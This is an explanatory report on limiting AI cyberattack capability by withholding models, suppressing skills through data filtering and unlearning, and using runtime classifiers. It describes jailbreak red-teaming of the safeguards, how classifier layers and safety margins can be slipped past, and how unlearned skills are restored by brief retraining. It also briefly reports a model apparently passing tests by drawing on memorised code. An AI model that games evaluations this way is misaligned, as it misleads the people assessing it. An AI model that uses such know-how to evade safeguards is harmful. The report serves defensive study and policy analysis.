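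Memorised code may also have raised some of GLM-5.3's scores. The testing company Irregular examined runs in which the model had found flaws planted in open-source code. In about 80% of them, the model had drawn on code memorised in training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular also gave the model 13 multi-stage attack scenarios, and it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks, so Z.ai's extra two weeks of safety work did little to limit what users could get it to do.

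Open-weight models prevent withholding from giving complete protection, and some commentators think they have already made it pointless. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, writes that freely available models are now extremely useful for organising attacks. But Kimi K3 failed to finish a single browser exploit in July, which shows that a model can be useful to attackers and still lack an important skill. Export controls could also lengthen the lag before open-weight models catch up. Lawfare mentions reports that the Chinese government is considering such controls on new open-weight models, though Lawfare also expects these models to be capable of hacking like that in the Hugging Face incident before long.

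The strongest closed models have moved well beyond Mythos Preview. On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network with much stronger defences than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. Both succeeded in every run they completed. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that a configuration mistake gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. If the lag of 4 to 7 months also applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September, open-weight models would match it between January and April 2027. AISI's warning about sudden jumps applies to this estimate too, so it is a rough guide for planning rather than a forecast.

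### What defenders can do in the interval

Glasswing found flaws faster than maintainers patched them. By May 22, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75 of them, or about 14%. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. The number of patches is low partly because maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and Anthropic may have missed some unannounced fixes. But maintainers were also overloaded. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report more slowly.

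A patch protects only those who install it. If a maintainer takes the full 90 days to fix a flaw, a preparation time of four months leaves users about one month to update, and a preparation time of seven months leaves them about four months. If the model finds a flaw in the third month of a four-month preparation time, the flaw may still be unpatched when attackers can find it too. Anthropic therefore advises software makers to release fixes faster, make updates easy to install, and press users who run software with known flaws to update.

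Some systems can't be updated that quickly. In *a year to fix security*, a post on a personal blog, jyn argues that deployment is the real difficulty, since critical systems often need an engineer on site or a carefully staged update to avoid downtime. A patched Linux kernel doesn't help a power grid that runs on Windows Server 2012. This makes the time gained by withholding a model less valuable, but defenders can still use it for measures that don't depend on any one patch. They can require a second proof of identity at login, tighten default settings, and keep logs that would reveal an intruder. After the December results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take legacy systems offline and to treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

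Defenders without access to the withheld model can start with a public one. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a code-scanning product based on Claude Opus 4.7, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. They patched flaws faster than the open-source maintainers largely because they were repairing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. Opus 4.7 would have missed some of the subtler flaws that Mythos Preview can find, but fixing the easier ones still leaves attackers fewer ways in.

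Developers can also use the interval to improve software before they release it, and many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview to check new code. Anthropic suggests using such models to rewrite old programs in memory-safe languages, which prevent errors like the FreeBSD overflow. A rewrite takes longer than a patch, but it removes a whole class of flaws, including those nobody has found.

AI-assisted attacks already show the need for these restrictions. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports recent ones on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department.

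### Objections to an invitation-only model

Withholding the stronger model most obviously disadvantages defenders whom Anthropic didn't invite. Lindner expects smaller companies in particular to have trouble keeping up with AI-assisted attacks. Anthropic responds that its partners maintain software many others rely on, so a repair by one partner protects everyone who installs the update. It has also given $4 million to open-source security groups and offers some of the tools it built for Glasswing to other qualifying security teams.

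This answer works for browsers, operating systems and shared libraries, but it doesn't help a company with flaws in its in-house software or mistakes in its network setup. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, for example, the company began its investigation with open-weight models and only later joined OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders. Anthropic thinks that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing had only about 200 members in June.

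Another objection is that a private company decided whose software to protect first. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which were among the first partners, also have a business interest in Anthropic's models because they sell access to them through their cloud services. jyn finds it "a little bit sketchy" that access to Glasswing and to OpenAI's Daybreak became a paid product once the initial funding ran out.

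In Anthropic's defence, someone had to choose quickly who got access, and the number of people an attack could harm is a reasonable basis for choosing. Anthropic consulted the US government before the June expansion, and Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, praised the companies involved. Leaving the choice to the government would also have been awkward because, according to MeriTalk, it was then in two legal disputes with Anthropic. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually take over such work, but six months later Anthropic was still deciding on access itself, so the objection still largely holds.

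Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos Preview "fear-based marketing". Calling a product too dangerous to sell does advertise its power, and Lindner was unsure how much of the danger was real. Willison (2026) defended the restriction on the day of the announcement in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. He is an independent software developer, but at that point he had little evidence beyond Anthropic's own claims.

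Stronger evidence came later, from people who had used or tested the model. Mozilla fixed hundreds of flaws that Mythos Preview had helped it find, and AISI confirmed that the model could complete a network attack that no earlier model had finished. These results don't depend on Anthropic's motives, though the announcement may well have served as marketing too. The Decoder reported that OpenAI had started its own access programme for defensive security work in February, two months before Altman's remark.

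## Reducing cyber skill in the public model

Withholding a model denies the public all of its capabilities, including ordinary coding and research skills. Capability suppression instead aims to produce a public model that is good at coding but poor at carrying out cyberattacks. If it succeeds, requests don't need to be filtered. The developer has to reduce the model's attack skill without reducing related skills, and that skill has to stay low even when someone tries to restore it.

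### Four ways to change the weights

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents and code, and gains most of its knowledge, which is stored in its weights. In later training, developers give the model tasks and adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely. They often check the attempts automatically, for example with a program that runs the model's code.

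The lightest form of suppression is to leave cyber tasks out of the later training, so the developer never rewards the model for writing an exploit or breaking into a practice network. The model keeps any cyber skill it learned from pretraining and ordinary coding practice, and lacks only the extra skill it would have gained by practicing attacks.

Data filtering acts earlier, on the pretraining text. The developer uses a keyword list or a classifier to find and remove text that teaches the unwanted subject, so the weights never store it. The developer has to choose the filter before pretraining, the most expensive part of training, and has to train again to correct a mistake.

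Unlearning starts from a finished model. The developer collects texts on the subject to forget and texts on everything to retain, then trains the model to do badly on one collection and as well as before on the other. A widely used method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), minimises this quantity:

L = average over forget texts of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α × average over retain texts of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

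Here h(x) is the pattern of activity at one chosen layer when the model processes text x, and h₀(x) is the same pattern in the original model. The vector u is a fixed random direction, c sets its length, and α sets how much the retained texts count. The first term pushes the model's internal state towards noise on texts about the forbidden subject, and the second keeps it close to the original model's on the retained texts. RMU changes only a few layers, so much of the stored knowledge may survive in the others.

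In localisation, the developer reserves part of the network for the dangerous subject during pretraining. Training examples labelled "dangerous" change only the reserved weights. After training, the developer sets those weights to zero to remove the capability. One training run can therefore yield two models, a complete one for vetted users and a reduced one for the public.

### Opus 4.7: a reduction too small to see

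Anthropic's April 2026 announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 mentions in a single parenthesis that the company tried to reduce the model's cyber skill. It does not name the method or claim success. Rory Bathgate, a journalist at ITPro, could not remember a developer trying to weaken its own frontier model before. He wrote in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’* that if the attempt worked, the Opus family could split into models that each lack some skill.

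The published scores are consistent with a successful reduction, because the coding score rose and the cyber score did not. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, Opus 4.7 scored 64.3%, up from 53.4% for Opus 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*. On CyberGym, where a model must trigger a software flaw given its description, Opus 4.7 scored 73.1%, compared with 73.8% for its predecessor.

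The 0.7-point fall is too small to be meaningful. It amounts to about 11 of 1,507 tasks, and with that many tasks, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about 1.1 points. The test setup affects scores even more. Anthropic first reported 66.6% for Opus 4.6, then raised the figure to 73.8% after changing the settings of the software that runs the test, a correction ten times as large as the difference between the two models.

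Opus 4.7's CyberGym score did not rise with its coding ability, which needs explaining. Mythos Preview scored 77.8% on SWE-bench Pro and 83.1% on CyberGym. A straight line from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview predicts a CyberGym score of about 78% for a model that codes as well as Opus 4.7, 5 points more than Opus 4.7 scored. But two models are a poor basis for a line, and Mythos Preview belongs to a different class of model.

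An outside comparison supports the same conclusion. AISI gave several models its expert-level cyber tasks, and Digital Watch reports a pass rate of 48.6% for Opus 4.7 and 52.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Opus 4.7 did better on SWE-bench Pro, a programming benchmark, where GPT-5.4 scored 57.7%. But the two companies' training data differ in many ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of one experiment.

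To measure that effect, Anthropic would have to train the same model twice, with and without the reduction, and publish both sets of scores. The differences would show how much the reduction lowered cyber skill and how much it also lowered coding skill. Without that comparison, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the reduction worked or Opus 4.7 would have gained little cyber skill anyway.

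Any effect was also short-lived in the Opus line. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8, the next model, reports 78.8% on CyberGym. Complete exploits in the Firefox test rose from 1.2% of attempts to 8.8%. The two models performed about equally on OSS-Fuzz.

### Opus 5: leaving the training out

Anthropic described a milder approach for Claude Opus 5, released in July. The system card states that the company "did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks" and attributes the model's cyber skill to general improvement. Press accounts put the choice more strongly. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic presented the model's weakness at exploits as deliberate, and Quartz (2026) reported that the company had also withheld cyber training from Opus 4.8.

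Opus 5's cyber skill still rose sharply. The table compares Opus 5, with safeguards off, to Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5, and the last column gives the share of the gap between those two models that Opus 5 closed. Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests multi-stage operations in simulated networks with active monitoring and simulated employees.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
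| OSS-Fuzz: a crash or better | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| ExploitBench: milestones reached | 40% | 70% | 78% | 79% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox 147: complete exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges completed | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |

(Opus 4.8 scored nothing on 61.5% of the OSS-Fuzz targets, which leaves 38.5% where it caused at least a crash.)

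Opus 5 almost caught up with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but remained well behind at exploiting them. On OSS-Fuzz, it took control of a program's execution on 4 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. This is what we would expect if practice at attacking mainly teaches a model to finish exploits.

However, leaving out cyber training evidently did not keep an early version of Opus 5 from attacking weakly defended networks in AISI's tests. It completed the 32-step range "The Last Ones" in 8 of 10 attempts, and AISI judged it similar to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On the harder range "Doing Life", it reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model.

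It is also doubtful that the training choice produced the whole gap in exploit writing. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi suspects that size matters too, because a larger model may gain more on the hardest and most dangerous tasks than on everyday ones. Anthropic's statement that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview for cyber tasks either supports him. If neither model had such training, its absence can't explain why Mythos Preview completed 70.8% of the Firefox exploits and Opus 5 completed 52.4%, or why Mythos Preview took full control of 12 OSS-Fuzz targets and Opus 5 took control of 4.

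Opus 5 averaged 10.14 of the 16 milestones on ExploitBench, slightly more than Mythos Preview's 9.90. Anthropic released Opus 5 to the public three and a half months after withholding Mythos Preview, and had given Opus 5 no deliberate cyber training. By then the public model had filters much like those on Fable 5, so Anthropic was not relying on suppression alone.

### Opus 5.5 and the end of the gap

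On September 1, Anthropic reported that its new restricted model, Mythos 5.1, substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all its cyber tests. Three weeks later it released Claude Opus 5.5 to the public. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 equals or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card.

Without safeguards, Opus 5.5 completed 67.6% of CyScenarioBench, twice the share Opus 5 completed two months earlier, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026). Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model, completed 46.1%, about the same as Mythos 5 and up from 3.3% for its predecessor, Sonnet 5. The sets of challenges may differ slightly, since Anthropic used nine for Opus 5 and ten in a later test of Opus 5.5, but one extra challenge can't account for gains this large.

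It is unclear whether Anthropic resumed cyber training. The executive summary of the Opus 5 card says that the company did not specifically train the model for cyber tasks, and the summary of the Opus 5.5 card contains no such statement. Anthropic may have dropped the restriction, or general progress may have made it irrelevant. Either way, suppression no longer works as a gate, because the public model now has as much measured cyber skill as the restricted one. A filter now limits public access to that skill by sending most cyber tasks to Opus 4.8, as Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes.

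In July, thezvi predicted that keeping the model small and leaving out cyber training "won't work for long". The restriction lasted 60 days. During that time, customers had a model that was near the top in general coding but clearly worse than Mythos 5 at finishing exploits, so the restriction did gain some time. A developer who chooses this method should measure the gap again at every release and have another gate ready.

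### What the research on filtering has achieved

Researchers have trained otherwise identical models with and without the intervention, a comparison the commercial releases did not include. Most of this work concerns biology or medicine, and the models are far smaller than commercial ones.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered medical content out of the training data for models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They compared dropping whole documents with dropping only the tokens that carried medical content. Token filtering reduced medical skill as much as document filtering did, with less damage to other skills. In their largest models, reaching a given level of medical skill took about 7,000 times as much computing power with the token filter as without it. The effect grew with model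 size, which is encouraging for using the method on commercial models.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker who holds a model's weights can restore knowledge that was removed. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents for a classifier to judge, and this filtering added less than 1% to the computation. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. The researchers then trained the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, for 10,000 steps. These models resisted relearning it far better than models that had gone through unlearning.

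In the same study, the method's main limit was that the filtered models could still use the missing information when the researchers put it in the prompt, as a search tool would. Filtering had removed their knowledge of the subject, but they could still reason about text they were given.

Anthropic's own trial had more modest results. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports the effect of removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. The model's score on questions about these weapons fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Filtering therefore removed a third of the model's margin over guessing, with no measurable loss on ordinary tests. Because the unfiltered model's score was already low, the experiment is weaker evidence of how a strong model would respond.

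### Localising knowledge, and unlearning it

Filters make mistakes, and a large model can learn a lot from the few documents that slip through. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) designed their localisation method for this problem. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, they trained a 254-million-parameter model on the English Wikipedia and directed biology knowledge into a removable part of the network. Once that part begins to specialise in biology, the model tends to learn unlabelled biology articles there too, so deleting it also removes knowledge the labels missed. With imperfect labels, the method gave a better trade-off than filtering between forgetting biology and retaining other knowledge. Relearning the biology took seven times as many training steps as it did after RMU.

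Unlearning has the worst record of the four methods, and it is the only one these researchers have tried on cyber knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an unlearning method called RMU, together with 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In Zephyr, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters, RMU lowered the cyber score from 44.0% to 28.2% and the biology score from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing would score 25%. The model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

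In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) restored most of the RMU model's ability in the hazardous subjects by training it on ten unrelated examples. Those examples can't teach a model virology or hacking, so RMU must have blocked access to the knowledge and left it in the weights. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested other unlearning methods, mainly on biology and in a model of 8 billion parameters, and undid leading methods within 16 steps of further training.

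Unlearning can be made harder to reverse by training a second model on the unlearned model's answers. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues applied unlearning to a model, then used its answers to train a partly randomised copy. The copy learned what the model still did, without the hidden remains of what it had stopped doing. On small models with language and arithmetic tasks, this resisted relearning about as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data. It took 60 to 80% of the compute needed to retrain, which would still be very expensive for a frontier model.

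The filtering and localisation results are good enough that a developer should take them seriously for biology, but for cyber these methods are promising but mostly unproven. None of these experiments removed cyber skill. The cyber questions in the WMDP benchmark test what a model knows, so a model can answer them badly and still write exploits if it reasons well about code.

### Why cyber is the harder case

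Dangerous biology depends heavily on specialised facts, such as which change to a virus has which effect, so a developer can filter out the documents that contain them and keep most other text. Exploit skill is harder to isolate because a model that can spot the FreeBSD overflow uses the same understanding to fix it, or to avoid the mistake in new code. Models learn both attack and defence from bug reports, patches and security advisories, and a developer who filtered them all out would probably get a model that writes less secure programs.

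The Claude models show how strongly cyber skill is connected to general ability. Anthropic says the weaker Sonnet 5, like Mythos Preview and Opus 5, probably owes its cyber skill to general capabilities rather than targeted training. Sonnet 5 completed 3.3% of CyScenarioBench and Opus 5 completed 33.7%, a tenfold difference that seems to come from general ability alone.

Unlearning can also weaken harmless security knowledge. RMU left Zephyr's scores in college computer science largely intact but clearly lowered its scores on ordinary, non-hazardous computer security questions. A company that sells a coding assistant can't easily accept that loss, because its customers want secure code. Anthropic changed its filters for Opus 5 specifically so that customers could look for flaws in their own source code.

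Missing facts are also easier to replace in cyber than in biology. An attacker can paste a published description of an exploit technique into the prompt or let the model look it up, and the *Deep Ignorance* models were able to use information supplied this way. A model with a computer also gets immediate feedback. It can run an exploit, see it crash, change it and try again hundreds of times, so it may rediscover a technique left out of its training. Someone trying to make a pathogen has to wait for laboratory results and do skilled practical work that a text model can't do for them.

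### Whether exploit writing can be separated

Suppression could target only the skill of turning a known flaw into a working attack, rather than everything connected with security. This skill seems partly separate from ordinary programming, since programmers rarely practise leaking memory addresses or chaining flaws together.

The test scores give the idea some support. Opus 4.8 nearly matched Mythos Preview at triggering known flaws but was far behind at finishing exploits. Opus 5 was as good as Mythos Preview at finding flaws on OSS-Fuzz (79.4% of targets versus 76.7%) but took full control of only a third as many programs. A model can therefore be excellent at finding flaws, which makes it useful to defenders, but much weaker at exploiting them.

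Targeted training also seems to add skill that general progress doesn't provide right away. The full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI made by training GPT-5.5 further, solved about one and a half times as many ExploitGym tasks as GPT-5.5. Some of that gain may come from fewer refusals, but the rest is skill that a developer can keep out of the public model by not training for it.

However, these gaps compare models at one moment, and they closed quickly. Opus 4.8 finished 2 exploits on ExploitBench and Opus 5 finished 99. Opus 5 had no deliberate cyber training, so it should not have improved that much if exploit writing were independent of coding and reasoning. More plausibly, exploit writing needs the same general abilities as finding flaws but at a higher level, which models reach later. If so, suppression would only delay the skill unless it also held back the general abilities,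 which customers pay for.

A controlled experiment could show whether exploit skill can be separated from general coding skill, though it would be expensive. A developer would train two strong coding models that differ only in whether their training includes exploit development, then compare them on ordinary engineering, finding flaws and writing complete exploits. If the model trained without it kept its coding scores and stayed weak at exploits through the next two model generations, that would be strong evidence that the skills can be separated.

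### The only gate that travels with open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer rely on withholding or runtime filters. Refusals remain because they are part of the weights, but a user can easily train them away without teaching the model any new skill. Of these measures, only suppression reduces the cyber skill that a user can recover.

This makes resistance to further training more important for open-weight models than for closed ones. Users of a closed model can only prompt it or use whatever training service the developer offers, but someone with the weights can run thousands of training steps on any material. An unlearning method that fails after 16 steps is nearly useless against such a person, while one that holds for 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens at least requires them to find a large amount of the right text and pay for the training.

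Training material for cyber attacks may be easy to find. Exploit write-ups, old flaws and practice challenges are public, and a computer can check automatically whether an attack worked. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, as a malicious user might. The trained model remained weaker than OpenAI o3, a closed model that the company rated below its High level for cyber. OpenAI had filtered data about biological and other mass-casualty weapons out of gpt-oss's pretraining, but the cyber risk stayed low because the model's general ability was limited. A model as strong as GLM-5.3 starts much closer to the skills an attacker wants, so the same training might result in a higher cyber risk.

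### Telling lost ability from refusal

A developer who claims to have reduced a skill should be able to show that the low scores don't come from filters or refusals.

Switching off the filters is the easiest way to check whether a public model has less cyber skill or is only blocked from using it. Opus 4.7 triggered 7.1% of the CyberGym flaws with its default safeguards and 73.1% without them. Opus 4.8 went from 1.0% to 78.8%, so the filters made the more capable model look less capable. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) reports a trial in which Opus 5.5 was blocked at the first prompt of every task under ordinary access. With access for approved penetration testers, the same model completed 34 of 50 attempts, so the public model already had that ability.

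The model can still refuse requests when the filters are off, so the developer also needs to test a version that almost never refuses, or present the task as a benchmark exercise, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol. If the model still fails, the tester can supply facts that may have been missing from its training, such as a description of the relevant technique, and allow many attempts. A model that succeeds with a page of notes has lost some knowledge but kept the skill, and an attacker could give it similar notes.

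The most demanding check is to train the model again. Brief training on harmless, unrelated material should not restore a skill that is really gone, so a sudden recovery shows that the skill was hidden. Training on cyber material will teach any capable model something, so the tester needs to compare the treated model with one that never learned the subject. If both improve at the same speed, the removal was probably real, but if the treated model improves much faster, it had kept part of the skill. The developer can also use the number of training steps and the amount of data needed to restore the skill as a direct estimate of the effort an attacker would need.

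## Refusals and filters at run time

A developer that leaves cyber skill in its public model has to stop people from using that skill for attacks. Anthropic tried to do this with Claude Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 has the same weights as the restricted Mythos 5, so the company relied only on refusals and filters to keep the public from misusing its strongest cyber model. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these safeguards.

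### One request, layer by layer

Suppose a user of the Claude app pastes in the source code of a file server and asks Fable 5 to find a flaw and write an exploit for it.

The model may refuse a request because Anthropic trained it to. These refusals rarely affect honest users. Anthropic tested Mythos 5, without filters, on harmful and harmless prompts from 16 areas of its usage policy, and the model refused only 0.03% of the harmless ones. It responded safely to 97.09% of the harmful ones, so about 3 in 100 got some help. The test covered many subjects besides hacking and used only single prompts. A determined attacker would keep trying, so a model that can write browser exploits needs another check.

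That check begins while the model is processing the request. A probe, which is a very small classifier, screens all traffic by examining the model's activations, the internal patterns of activity that the text produces. Because activations reflect everything the model processes, a suspicious file can trigger the probe as easily as a suspicious question. Once triggered, the probe passes the conversation to a second classifier, a separate language model, which uses the probe's result in deciding whether to block the exchange.

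Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers on harmful exchanges, altered to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and on attacks that its automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks that a model carries out on its own, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

Using two stages reduces false alarms. In an invented example, the probe wrongly flags 20% of harmless exchanges and the second classifier wrongly confirms 20% of those, so they block only 4% of harmless exchanges. But two stages also let more attacks through than the probe alone would. If each stage catches 99% of the harmful exchanges it examines, the pair catches about 98%, because the second classifier never examines anything the probe missed.

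A harmless-looking request can also lead to a harmful answer. For example, a user might ask why a program crashes, and the model might write an exploit to find out. Anthropic therefore designed the classifiers to act on harmful output as well as harmful requests.

If the classifiers block the file-server request, the app falls back to Claude Opus 4.8. At launch, software that used Fable 5 through Anthropic's API had no automatic fallback by default. It received a refusal with a category code, and its developer could send the request to another model.

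Falling back to Opus 4.8 for high-risk requests gives attackers nothing new, because anyone can already use Opus 4.8 directly. This is a better argument for fallback than the one in Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), which says that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete such requests. That claim is too strong, since in one of Anthropic's tests an automated attacker got Opus 4.8, with its default safeguards, to complete 57% of a set of short offensive tasks.

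The last layer is a review of stored traffic, which can reveal abuse that the filters missed. According to CMOtech UK, Anthropic required 30-day retention of all traffic on its Mythos-class models, including traffic through other companies' services. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic promised not to train new Claude models on the data or use it for anything but safety, to log every time a person looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. The company wanted to use the data to find new attacks and reduce false alarms.

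Consumer plans already had a retention period, so the change mainly affected businesses, many of which objected. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the alternative Anthropic introduced in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the system protects customers as well as storing nothing would, while still letting the company act against misuse.

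Claude Opus 5, released in July, had no retention requirement. Anthropic presented this as consistent with earlier Opus models, but Opus 5 was almost as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws. Whether a customer's traffic was available for later review therefore depended on the product line as well as on how dangerous the model was.

### What the filters were supposed to block

In a post after the launch, Anthropic sorted cyber requests into four categories and explained how it wanted Fable 5's classifiers to treat each.

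| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, evading antivirus software, moving stolen data out of a network | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit writing, moving between machines in a network, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
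| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
| Benign use | Secure coding, fixing known flaws, installing patches, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably a false alarm |

Offline monitoring adds a check on requests that the filters allow. The filters' categories exclude web scraping, cheating in games and fraud that involves no hacking, although other classifiers cover some of these.

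The prohibited category includes some things that defenders do regularly, such as trying to evade their own detection software to test whether it works. Anthropic blocks evasion anyway because it is common in real attacks and helps attackers much more than defenders.

The boundary between low-risk and high-risk flaw-finding is especially difficult to enforce because it depends on whether other available models could find the same flaw. When a request arrives, nobody knows yet what flaw the code contains, if any, so a classifier can only estimate the risk from the kind of code and the way the user asks. The boundary also moves as other models improve, so a request that is high-risk in June may be low-risk by December.

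### The safety margin

Classifiers make mistakes, so a developer has to choose whether to err toward blocking harmless requests or allowing harmful ones. Anthropic deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless but not clearly safe, a band it calls the safety margin.

For example, if a classifier scores each request from 0 (harmless) to 1 (dangerous), a filter that blocks everything above 0.8 will miss dangerous requests that score 0.7. Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 adds a safety margin that catches those requests, but it also blocks all the harmless requests that score between 0.4 and 0.8.

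The margin also protects against weak jailbreaks. If a disguise lowers the score of a dangerous request from 0.9 to 0.6, the request gets past a cut-off of 0.8 but not past one of 0.4. Some disguises will get requests from inside the margin past the lower cut-off, but the answers to those requests are probably harmless.

For Fable 5, Anthropic made the margin much larger than in any earlier launch, knowing this would frustrate users. The system card cites both safety and the commercial benefit of launching sooner. Anthropic focused on making the classifiers robust and broad before launch, and left improving their precision until afterwards.

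### Attacks on the safeguards before launch

Before the release, Anthropic and outside testers tried to break the safeguards, looking for both narrow and universal jailbreaks. For most of this work, they used a set of realistic offensive tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete, so if a stronger model failed, the likely reason was a refusal or a block, not a lack of skill.

Several tests used Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. The table gives the main results from the system card.

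| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single offensive questions within hours; later, several steps of some longer tasks, but no reliable completion |
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one of the simpler tasks; no universal one |
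| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns in each run | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days to adapt one jailbreak; about five days looking for a universal one | One exploit for a Firefox flaw and several simpler tasks; no universal jailbreak |

Two other companies found less. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get help with ransomware and failed. ALICE also failed to complete any task, but it noticed that the filters blocked some borderline requests and allowed similar ones.

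Anthropic also ran the automated attacker against older models, which provides the clearest comparison. The attacker completed 73% of the tasks on Opus 4.7 and 57% on Opus 4.8, both with default safeguards, compared with 5% on Fable 5. Anthropic considers the successes on Fable 5 minor because some of the tasks were simple and had defensive uses.

The bug bounties are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Participants couldn't automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, though real attackers can do both. Identity checks and a short schedule also limited the number of attempts on Fable 5 itself. The public competition avoided that problem by using Opus 4.8, but a probe trained on one model's activations isn't identical to one trained on another's.

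AISI's result matters most because it shows what skilled attackers can do in little time. One unnamed partner had tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on harmful single requests, and Fable 5 complied with none. AISI's testers wrote their own jailbreak within hours. This suggests the safeguards could stop people who copy a published method but not experts who develop a new one, at least for single questions. Whole attacks were much harder, and AISI had not gotten Fable 5 to complete long tasks reliably when it reported to Anthropic. It was still improving its method when Fable 5 went on sale.

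Anthropic had said that it expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. They roughly met that standard on long tasks but not on single questions, though a single answer is less useful to an attacker than a complete operation. AISI also warned that the hours it reported couldn't be used to compare the safeguards with those of other models, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks for the first time.

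Tests of Opus 5 in July had similar results. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one task, using prompting that it didn't expect to work elsewhere. 10a Labs found nothing in about 16 hours. An automated attacker from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, made 150 attempts on each task without success.

### What the filters cost ordinary users

At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions triggered no filter, so the filters were a minor problem for most customers. But they affected programmers much more than people who write letters, a difference that an average across all sessions does not show.

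Figures in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 show how much more. FrontierBench is a set of 74 difficult tasks in science and engineering that a model completes by typing commands on a computer. Anthropic ran it on both models:

- Fable 5: the filters flagged 42% of calls to the model, in 26% of the trials.
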